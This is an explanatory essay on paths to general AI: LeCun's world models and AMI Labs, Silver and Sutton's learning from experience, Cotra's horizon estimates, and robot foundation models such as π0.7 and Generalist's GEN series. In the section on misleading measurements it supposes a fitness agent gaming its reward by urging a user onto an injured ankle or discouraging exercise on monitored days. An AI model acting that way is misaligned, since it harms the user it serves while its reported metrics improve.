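One way to limit this is to take fewer, longer steps. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models, each of which predicts further ahead and in less detail than the one below. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the top level planned a route without regard to the position of the legs. The levels below turned the route into nearer goals and finally into leg movements. The success rate rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three.

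A fourth level reduced it to 63%. Even three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples. H-JEPA also produced better plans for a real robot arm when the researchers compared them with existing recordings, which is an easier test than using the plans to control the arm.

### What AMI Labs has produced

*H-JEPA* lists all five of its authors as affiliated with Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after he left Meta in November 2025. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it had no product or research results of its own (LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would not behave like a typical startup that "can release a product in three months" (Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*).

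AMI's output since then has been research. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) notes that until *H-JEPA* appeared in October, most papers by AMI's staff were tied to their previous employers. The RoboJEPA paper credits Meta and several research institutes in Montreal, although the article presents it as AMI's work. One of the paper's senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, who also led the V-JEPA 2 paper, has since joined AMI.

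The company has said very little about products. Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, described it in September as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. After the release of Genie 4 in late October, FutureSearch was still forecasting when AMI's first product would appear. AMI's clearest result of its own in its first year was a better way to plan in simulated environments.

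LeCun is sure that some approaches won't work, but he has been much less definite about when his own will. AMI plans to build a "universal world model" as the basis for a generally intelligent system, but in March 2026 LeCun gave no date for even the first version, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

LeCun's only dated statement is from a talk at Brown University in April 2026. The five years he mentioned run to spring 2031, which is at best when researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level AI, not when they would reach it. The Metaculus median for general AI is November 2030, a few months earlier. A forecaster who trusts that median should therefore not expect LeCun's program to bring general AI sooner. One who expects language models to stall has no date from LeCun for calculating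 how much time his program would save.

The progress so far doesn't indicate a date either. Four years after LeCun proposed the architecture, its largest version picked up an object and put it in the right place in about a quarter of attempts.

### Whether language models need replacing

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued in a debate with LeCun that existing language-model architectures may be enough. If he is right, developers can train the models they already have on whatever physical data proves useful, without waiting for a new kind of AI to mature.

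LeCun thinks that text leaves out too much about the world, and that models which predict in full detail, as language models do with words, can't cope with the unpredictable parts of the physical world. AMI's founding statement, reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), says that generative approaches "do not work well" for much real-world sensor data. Someone could agree with him about text and still expect Brown's architectures to learn from video.

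The architectures are also more alike than the debate suggests. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are built from transformers, the type of network behind language models, and differ from language models mainly in what they learn to predict. Atlas, which unlike them generates images and video, is also a transformer, and World Labs says it keeps improving with more computation.

Direct comparisons have given mixed results. V-JEPA 2 beat Cosmos, a generative model, on almost every task. RoboJEPA did far better at grasping and lifting than π0.5, which takes instructions in words, but succeeded only half as often at pick-and-place. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the robot data used to adapt it. They caution that the models differed in their training and the kinds of instructions they received, so the comparison can't show which approach is better.

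LeCun has since offered new evidence for his side. On 29 October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which they claim that a small, well-trained model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*). If the result holds up, it is a reason to expect cheaper and better robots. It is weaker evidence about AGI defined without physical tasks, because a model with a poorer picture of the world might still be much better at law or mathematics.

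Assran and colleagues at Meta also tried combining the two approaches, by connecting V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model. They asked the combined system questions about videos. It scored 84% on a test of perception, and on several such tests it did better than any other system of its size. Video added to what the language model could do but did not replace the model, which is broadly consistent with Brown's view. But the questions were about what happens in videos, so we can't tell from the scores whether the language model also got better at reasoning about a contract or a proof.

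## Learning from experience: Silver and Sutton's proposal

David Silver and Richard Sutton want machines to learn by acting and seeing what happens, whereas LeCun wants them to learn mostly by watching the world. Silver played a central part in developing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that the data AI agents generate through their own interactions will eventually far exceed the human-written data that models learn from today.

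Silver and Sutton use "experience" broadly. A robot that drops a cup gains experience, but so does a program that runs code and gets an error message. So their proposal supports the case for physical access only if AGI needs the robot's kind of experience.

### How the agents would learn

Language models have mostly worked in short episodes, in which someone asks a question, the model answers, and little or nothing carries over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want each agent to have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. An AI language tutor could then track which words a student keeps forgetting, detect when a teaching method has stopped working and try another. It could also give the student a harder lesson today in order to improve their exam result next year.

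The agents would do more than exchange text. Some agents already operate computers, and others might read environmental sensors, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. Sensors and telescopes give an agent access to the physical world without a humanlike body.

Silver and Sutton propose that rewards come from the measured consequences of an agent's actions. At present, an expert might score a model's cake recipe just by reading it. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone eat the cake and report whether it was tasty. They call such rewards "grounded", meaning that they come from the agent's environment. (Harnad wrote about grounding in a different sense, the link between words and things.) They also cite a hypothesis that a single reward, pursued well enough in a complex environment, could produce broad intelligence. For example, an agent rewarded only for profit might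 have to learn about customers, accounts and contract law.

Users rarely want to improve just one measurement, so the proposal has two levels. A neural network would turn a request such as "improve my fitness" into a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent would try to increase that reward, and the user's occasional reports of satisfaction would be used to adjust the network.

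The agent would plan with a world model that predicts how its actions will change these measurements. A health assistant might compare the likely effects of recommending a gym or a podcast, choose one, then correct its model when the real data came in. V-JEPA 2 was used to plan a robot arm's movements in a similar way, but only seconds ahead, while a health assistant would have to predict months ahead.

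### Why human data might set a ceiling

Silver and Sutton think developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that nobody can learn an undiscovered theorem or technology by imitating existing text. Human ratings have a similar limit, because a rater who doesn't recognize a better strategy won't reward it. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, discovered strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, but a grandmaster rating its moves one by one might have given some of them low scores.

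Silver and Sutton also worry that a model trained on human thought could inherit human mistakes. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these explanations by making predictions and running experiments.

Only this last argument clearly implies that an AI needs contact with the physical world. An AI can search for a new theorem inside a computer and check the proof there. It might also discover something by combining two published results that nobody has read together, so human data doesn't limit it to what someone already knows. But if no existing theory or simulation can show whether a new alloy will crack, somebody has to make the alloy and test it.

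### AlphaProof's practice with a proof checker

The paper's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton write that it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe the training in more detail:

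1. A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs.
3. A separate language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Even a bad translation was useful, because the resulting statement was still something to prove or disprove.
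4. AlphaProof attempted these problems and learned from the results.

The two accounts count different things, since a proof has many steps and a problem isn't a proof.

AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The system receives the current assumptions and the goals left to prove, then proposes a step. Lean either rejects the step or applies it and returns the updated assumptions and goals. AlphaProof loses one point for each step, so training favors shorter proofs.

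The fourth stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of extra training on variants of each. A second system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

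Hubert and colleagues found that practice also improved AlphaProof's results on problems it had never seen, and that more practice helped with the hardest ones. It solved 33.2% of a set of past Olympiad problems with two minutes of search on one chip, and 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days of extra practice per problem.

AlphaProof is good evidence that an AI can learn from its own attempts what it could not learn by imitation alone. But all the feedback came from a proof checker, so it is not evidence that physical access would help. AlphaProof also began with an enormous amount of human writing, and the skill it gained was in competition mathematics. We can't infer from its training how quickly an AI could learn in a laboratory, where a result may take a day and the measurement may be wrong.

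### What Silver and Sutton have done since

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes the company's aim of building an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round. Three of the six people it later hired as "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game *StarCraft II*.

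The company plans to rely on reinforcement learning, which does not require robots. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that it would use Google's data centers and Nvidia chips. Given its staff and this investment in computing, much of its agents' experience may come from software. Silver is familiar with that setting, but he and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing agents never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended reality.

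Silver has also worked on the learning method. In an interview that onepercentrule describes in *deepmind built an ai that invents*, he confirmed that DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms that outperformed human-designed ones. If better algorithms let an agent learn the same thing from fewer attempts, they could matter as much to timelines as more robots.

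Sutton left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, and launched Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed in July 2026. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that they want an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sutton thinks such an agent needs "fundamentally new ideas", whereas he and Silver wrote in their paper that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation.

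In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed defend the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it will always need updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, developers can't replace most real experience with generated worlds like Genie's, and an agent has to learn at the speed of real events.

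Silver and Sutton don't give a date for AGI. They call the transition to the era of experience "imminent", but they are predicting how developers will train AI, and that could happen years before any system matches people. Oak Lab's goal specifies an agent's size and power consumption but not a date. A forecaster who finds the proposal convincing still has to estimate how long collecting the experience would take.

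### Two limits on speed

Suppose an AI needs *H* hours of experience, and *N* machines each supply *h* hours a day. The machines together supply *N* × *h* hours a day, so

collection time ≥ *H* / (*N* × *h*) days

Running 16 hours a day, 1,000 machines take 62.5 days to accumulate a million hours (1,000,000 / (1,000 × 16)). Doubling the number of machines halves the time.

Some learning also has to happen in order, because the result of one experiment determines what to try next. If there are *K* such steps and each result takes τ days, then

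waiting time ≥ *K* × τ days

In this formula, τ is the serial feedback time, the wait for one result before the learner can choose its next action. The number of machines doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand successive one-day experiments take 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, however many machines are available. If the AI needs both the hours of experience and the sequence of experiments, it needs at least the longer of the two times.

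| Machines | Time to collect a million hours | Time for 1,000 successive one-day experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 625 days | 1,000 days |
| 1,000 | 62.5 days | 1,000 days |
| 10,000 | 6.25 days | 1,000 days |

The two limits are equal when *N* = *H* / (*h* × *K* × τ), which is 62.5 machines in this example. With 63 machines, the AI could collect its million hours while the sequence of experiments was still running. Another 10,000 machines would collect far more data, but they wouldn't finish the sequence any sooner.

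Extra machines can sometimes reduce the number of steps, though. Say a laboratory wants to find the temperature, within a 1,000-degree range, at which a powder turns into a crystal, and each firing takes a day. With one furnace, the laboratory can test the middle of the range, discard half and repeat, finding the temperature to within a degree in ten days. With nine furnaces, it can divide the remaining range into ten parts each day and finish in three days. With 999, it can finish in one.

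This works because the chemists know all the possible answers in advance, which researchers often don't. The crystal might form but crack as it cools. The chemists might then add an ingredient to stop the cracking, and discover that the ingredient reacts with the container. They couldn't have tested a better container on the first day because nobody knew the container would be a problem.

### What this means for automated laboratories

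In an automated laboratory, machines prepare and measure samples, and a program uses the results to choose what to make next. This is close to Silver and Sutton's idea of a scientific agent that runs its own experiments. Such a laboratory is a better test of their proposal than a household robot, because the agent needs only enough dexterity to handle its samples.

The first speed limit is severe even here. A laboratory that makes and measures 50 samples a day would need about 4,400 years to run as many trials as AlphaProof had practice problems. A thousand such laboratories would need 4.4 years and an enormous amount of material. So an AI that learns from physical experiments has to learn much more from each trial than AlphaProof did, or do most of its practice outside the laboratory.

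Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent looking for a stronger material could take its reward from a materials simulator. This would be much faster than making and testing each candidate, but the agent would learn from the simulator's approximation of the material, which Sutton warns against in his big world hypothesis. A sensible compromise would be to try thousands of candidates in the simulator, make the best fifty and use their measurements to correct the simulator, though each correction would still have to wait for real samples to be made and measured.

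A successful laboratory wouldn't necessarily bring AGI closer, because its agent might learn a lot about ceramics without learning anything useful in an unrelated field such as tax law. The gain would be more general if the agent learned how to design experiments and used that skill in other fields. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained never had to do this.

Silver and Sutton discuss this delay in a passage about safety. Trials of a new drug take time even if an AI designed it, and Silver and Sutton think such waits may act as "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. This slowness is part of what reassures them, whereas supporters of physical AI usually present contact with the world as a faster route.

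### Slow feedback in Cotra's forecast

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, an influential report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. She accounted for slow feedback through the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience a model needs, on average, before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. This may be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for running a company.

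In simplified form, her formula is

training computation = computation per second × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

Cotra applies the formula to an AI that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a network with about 3 billion parameters that performs 10¹¹ operations a second. She estimates that a network of this size needs about 65 billion horizons of data, based on how data requirements grow with network size. The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she priced at $200 million. With a horizon of one second, the formula would give about $56,000.

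That calculation is about money, because a computer can run many games at once and faster than real time. A robot can't speed up the physical world. If the AI needed 65 billion hours of physical tasks instead of games, a million robots working 16 hours a day would take about 11 years. Nobody knows whether learning physical tasks would take that many hours, but the example shows how the same horizon can take far longer outside a computer.

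Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and her median estimates for the main group of scenarios spanned about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, a ten-million-fold range. With the longest horizons, she thought developers would have to run the model much faster than real time and get only a tiny part of its data from interaction with people. So even where long experience matters most, the AI would get most of it in simulation.

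*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the median date in Cotra's report as 2050, which now looks too late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that Cotra underestimated how quickly effective computing power would grow. That mistake isn't evidence for or against her view of horizons.

Progress on longer tasks is more relevant. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that a data center can't practise founding a company a billion times a day. Yet METR found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. One explanation is that long projects consist of shorter ones. Mark Zuckerberg didn't practise building 20-year companies before he founded Facebook. He wrote a website, raised money and hired people, and worked out each stage as he reached it. An AI that learns to divide projects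 this way might need few or no long experiments.

Cotra also suggests that people can shorten the wait by rewarding behavior that usually leads to good results later. Parents, for example, praise a child for brushing her teeth without waiting to see whether she gets cavities. But Silver and Sutton say this kind of judgment holds AI back, because the agent can't discover a better method than the one people already approve of. Developers therefore have to choose between quick feedback that may limit what the agent can learn and slower feedback that may avoid that limit.

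### When measurements mislead

Measured rewards also have problems. The fitness agent could raise a user's step count by persuading her to walk on an injured ankle, or lower her heart rate by discouraging exercise on the days she wears her monitor. The measurements would improve while she became less fit. Silver and Sutton reply that the user's complaints would gradually correct the reward, but they admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post about their proposal, objects that they never explain how the two-level process would work.

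Correcting rewards could lengthen AI timelines because someone has to notice each mistake before anyone can fix it. If the ankle takes three weeks to swell, the correction comes three weeks late. Each revised reward may then need another round of experience, and these rounds have to happen one after another, so extra machines can't shorten the sequence.

Noise adds further delay. Suppose a person's resting heart rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of three beats a minute, and a new exercise routine lowers it by one beat a minute. To detect the change with reasonable confidence (an effect twice the size of its standard error), the agent would need about 72 days of data on the old routine and 72 on the new one, assuming the daily variations are independent. With a thousand users, it could average out most of the noise in a day or so. But if the exercise took two months to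 work, the agent would still have to wait that long, however many users or machines it had.

### The success of human text

The other main objection is that human text has taken AI much further than Silver and Sutton's argument might suggest. In November 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude, which began by learning from human writing, worked with the mathematician Levent Alpoge to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that no human had proved. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

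Silver and Sutton could fairly claim some of the credit. Developers now train language models partly through reinforcement learning, and the 2025 paper already counted the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a success for learning from experience. The paper also doubted only that imitation "in isolation" would produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. The Riemann proof is harder to reconcile with Sutton's later position. In June 2026, The Decoder reports, he argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and therefore can't make real discoveries. Perhaps it can't evaluate them unaided, but a proof checker can do much of the evaluation for it.

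*Experience Is More Than Reward* also argues that text both records what people already know and gives an agent new observations, instructions and disagreements. A chemist can email an AI this morning's test results, and the AI can suggest what to try in the afternoon. It then learns from a physical experiment without a robot, although it has to wait for the results as the chemist does.

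## Robot fleets and the companies that expect general intelligence from them

Folding a shirt is harder to describe to an AI than a chemistry experiment, because nobody can put into words every small correction their fingers make. Companies that want robots to learn such skills have to record the movements, either by putting sensors on people or by operating robots by remote control. They then train large networks on the recordings.

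Some of these companies expect their robots to lead to general intelligence. Generalist, an American startup, wrote in April 2026 that machines have to experience the physical world before "all the knowledge on Wikipedia can finally make sense". If that is right, robot data should eventually improve a machine's grasp of history and chemistry as well as its skill at physical tasks like laundry. So far, there is much better evidence that it improves physical skills than that it improves academic knowledge.

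### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a large network, trained on many robots and tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, makes one of the leading families. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain how they built its newest named model:

1. They started with Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters that had already learned from pictures and text.
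2. They added a smaller network, the "action expert", which produces movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into 50 commands, or about one second of movement on most of the company's robots.
3. They trained the model on recordings of people operating robots, robots working alone, people doing chores while wearing cameras, and material from the web.

Training maximizes the average of

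log π(*a* | *o*, *C*)

where *a* is the next series of commands in a recording, *o* is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors have recently registered, and *C* is the prompt. In other words, the model learns to give a high probability to whatever the operator did next.

Some of the operators that robots copy are clumsy, so Ai and colleagues include more than the task in the prompt. They label recordings with the speed of the work, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they always ask for a score of 5 and no mistakes. In a test with T-shirts and shorts, the model trained with these labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while a model trained without them could get worse.

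Even perfect demonstrations aren't enough. As Physical Intelligence explains, a robot that puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place ends up in a situation a bit different from its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Reinforcement learning lets it practise recovering from such mistakes. The company first trained separate models this way to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. It then added recordings of their work to π0.7's training, and the single model matched the specialists and was faster at building boxes and folding the more varied laundry.

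π0.7 owes a lot to the internet. About four-fifths of its parameters started with values from Gemma 3. It can also work with a second network that draws the scene as it should look a few seconds later, and that network started as an image generator trained on web data. The drawings were essential when the researchers asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its recordings only showed food going the other way. So π0.7's successes are not purely a result of physical experience.

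### An unfamiliar kitchen and an air fryer

Physical Intelligence had designed an earlier model, π0.5, to work in homes that were not in its training data, but called it "far from perfect". Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were also absent from its training data. When given three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying things away or cleaning up a spill, π0.7 followed far more of them correctly than π0.5 did.

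Across all experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks from its training data. Its success rate fell to 60% to 80% when the task was new or the robot had never done it before.

One of those robots had two heavy industrial arms, and nobody had recorded it folding laundry. π0.7 still folded a T-shirt in 80% of attempts, although it had to grip the cloth differently from the smaller robot in the recordings. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The result is impressive, but the operators were working through an unfamiliar machine and would hardly ever have failed with their own hands.

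Longer tasks were harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a plainer account of the same model, reports that a robot asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the researchers trained a second model to give the instructions, and the robot could then do the task without human coaching.

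Ai and colleagues also tried to find out where π0.7 had learned about air fryers. After a long search, they found two of their own recordings of a robot closing one, plus some from a public dataset, and concluded that web data had probably contributed too. They admit that with so much training data, it is hard to tell which tasks are really new to the model.

Some of these robots already do paid work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot running π0.6 worked without help 92% of the time, so it needed help for about five minutes of every hour.

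In October, Physical Intelligence let outside firms adapt its models. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how these firms record demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One firm repeated this for four days to get a robot to smooth the rough edges of small metal parts. Each round depends on the results of the last, so extra robots can't shorten the sequence much. Physical Intelligence also says that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need an entire company to develop them. An AGI that could learn a new job the way a human colleague does would not need a separate company for each one.

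### Generalist's half a million hours

Generalist relies much less on the internet. It trains its GEN models from scratch, mainly on recordings of people handling objects while wearing low-cost devices. It uses robot data only when training a model for a particular task on a particular robot. By November 2025, when the company published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, it had 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

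The announcement's main claim was that performance improves predictably with data. Generalist trained models on different amounts of it, adapted each one to 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted a person's next movement. The error followed

error = (D_c / D)^α

where *D* is the number of recorded movements in the training data, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the tasks. Models also had to be big enough to benefit. Those with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued.

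How much time this saves depends heavily on α. To halve the error, a developer needs 2^(1/α) times as much data. If α were 0.5, that would be four times as much, and a company with half a million hours could collect the rest in about three years at 10,000 hours a week. If α were 0.2, it would need 32 times as much, which would take about 30 years at the same rate. (Both values are only examples, and Generalist said in 2025 that its collection was speeding up.)

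The formula also has no term like RoboJEPA's constant E, the error that remains however much computation developers add. It therefore implies that enough data would remove nearly all of the error, but Generalist can check this only up to the amount of data it has. A small error in predicting movements does not guarantee that a robot will finish a job, but in blind tests on real robots, models with more pretraining completed more tasks.

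GEN-1 followed in April 2026, trained on more than half a million hours. For three tasks, Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a model that had no pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Its pretraining clearly helped, but Generalist had also improved its algorithms and added reinforcement learning, so we can't credit the whole gain over GEN-0 to the extra recordings. The company also chose the tasks, and it says others it tried did not reach 99%.

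In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported something closer to general learning. After one demonstration of a new task, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the model attempted the task with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations raised the average to 83%.

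GEN-1.5 could also improvise. After Generalist trained it to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana in the same way. Given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, a movement nobody had demonstrated. Wired reporters who watched the robots found them inconsistent, and the company agreed, according to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*.

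Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, promoted the company's GEN-1.5 model as the "GPT-3 moment for robotics". A month later, Gao Yang of Spirit AI, a competitor, was still predicting such a moment for mid-2027. They can both be sincere, because nobody has agreed on what would count as a GPT-3 moment. Like GPT-3, GEN-1.5 can learn from an example in its prompt, but people used GPT-3 for a far wider range of tasks.

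### Thirty-one childhoods

LeCun estimates that a child is awake for about 16,000 hours before the age of four. By comparison, LingBot-VLA 2.0, a robot model from China's Ant Group, learned from 50,000 hours of robot recordings and 10,000 hours of video filmed from people's point of view, according to topicqueue's *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T*.

| Model | Hours of recordings | Multiples of a child's first four years |
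|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA | 6,692 | 0.4 |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 60,000 | 3.75 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 17 |
| GEN-1 | more than 500,000 | more than 31 |

No GEN model can do most of what a four-year-old can, even though Generalist collects 10,000 hours of recordings a week. At that rate, it takes 11 days to record about as many hours as a child has been awake by age four. The recordings are also mostly of people handling objects, while a child spends many of those hours in a stroller or listening to a story.

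This is partly because nobody trained it to. The GEN models learn to predict the next movement, and someone packing boxes rarely has to explain a joke or work out why another person is crying. A child who only packed and folded would not develop normally either, even with thirty-one childhoods' worth of practice.

GEN-1.5's memory also covers only the last 30 seconds, whereas a child who hides a toy before lunch may look for it afterwards. Children choose their own experiments, while GEN models are pretrained on actions that other people chose.

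The learning method may also use data inefficiently, as Aw and colleagues' results with children's video suggest. If this is the main problem, a new algorithm could bring a sudden improvement without any more robots. If the recordings are missing something important, companies may have to replace their equipment and collect much of the data again.

Rodney Brooks thinks that something is missing, and that it is touch. In an essay in September 2025, he argued that today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records nothing from any of them. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, although nothing was wrong with their eyes or muscles. He adds that speech and image recognition succeeded only after engineers had spent decades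 learning to capture sound and pictures well, and nobody has comparable experience with touch. (Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids.)

His point also applies to recordings from wearable devices. A person who feels a jar slipping squeezes harder. The camera records the tighter grip but not the slip that prompted it, so the model trains on the right response without its cause. GEN-1.5 uses readings from sensors other than cameras, but Generalist does not say whether they measure touch.

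However, robots running π0.7 peel vegetables and fold shirts using only cameras and joint positions. Wrist cameras can show cloth bunching or a carrot starting to roll, which may replace some of what fingers would feel. Robots can evidently do more without touch than Brooks's argument suggests, though this doesn't show that they could light a match. His argument is about dexterity, so it matters mainly if AGI is defined to include physical work.

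Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares robot data with the text used to train language models. He estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read what a leading model is trained on. If the person read day and night, that would take 876 million hours, about 1,750 times the size of GEN-1's dataset. Generalist would need almost 1,700 years to collect that much data at 10,000 hours a week, or about 11 years if its dataset doubled every year.

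But we don't know how many hours of handling objects are worth an hour of reading, and a model like π0.7 starts with much of what Gemma learned. Goldberg thinks engineers should use conventional methods to make robots useful now, so that the robots collect data while they earn money. He co-founded a company that sells package-sorting robots, which work roughly this way.

### Whether robot training helps with anything else

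All the results so far involve problems with physical objects. To support Generalist's claim about Wikipedia, researchers would have to show transfer, meaning that training on physical tasks also improves reasoning about other subjects.

In an early test reported in 2023, Google researchers connected PaLM, a language model, to robot sensors and trained the combination, called PaLM-E, on robot tasks together with pictures and text. PaLM-E learned the robot tasks better than a model trained on robot data alone, so the internet data helped with robotics. There was no sign that the robot training improved its language skills. On tests of writing and answering questions, the smallest PaLM-E lost about 87% of the original model's performance, and the largest lost about 4%.

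Developers still guard against this kind of loss. During π0.7's training, its action expert uses what the vision and language network computes, but corrections to the action expert don't change that network. Physical Intelligence describes an earlier method for training robot models as a way to "maintain internet-scale knowledge". The company evidently thinks physical training could damage general knowledge, at least if engineers do it carelessly.

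*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) trained one model to move robot arms, play games, plan and operate software through a screen, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. It found that mixing these areas was important for doing well at unfamiliar tasks. Operating software isn't physical, so this is some evidence that skills can spread beyond robots. But every task involved choosing actions towards a goal, and none tested whether the model had become better at mathematics or law.

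Games provide the best evidence for wider transfer. In 2025, Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained an image-reading model on simple arcade-style games such as *Snake*, and it got better at mathematics problems with diagrams without practising any mathematics. Steering a snake around a board is a simple form of virtual embodiment, so this result supports the idea that acting in a space can improve reasoning. That year, however, Bo Liu and colleagues found that a language model also got better at mathematics after playing a small version of poker against itself, and poker involves no movement through space. The benefit may come from practising with clear rewards, which developers can provide much more cheaply with software than with robots.

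Generalist could test its claim by training a GEN model and an untrained network of the same size on the same text, then comparing how much text each needed before it could answer questions about history or chemistry. If the GEN model needed half as much, physical experience would have a measurable benefit for general reasoning.

Much of the recent research tests the reverse, whether language models can control robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several models' control of simulated walking robots, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. In September, an OpenAI employee connected the company's new GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the results after five attempts as "astonishingly good".

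The robotics company XDOF then ran more systematic tests, in which models controlled a real two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Other models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 earlier attempts.

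A doubling in two months is fast for robotics, and it came with an update to a general-purpose model. OpenAI has robotics staff, so robot data may have contributed. If it didn't, the doubling fits the idea that capable robots are a by-product of general intelligence.

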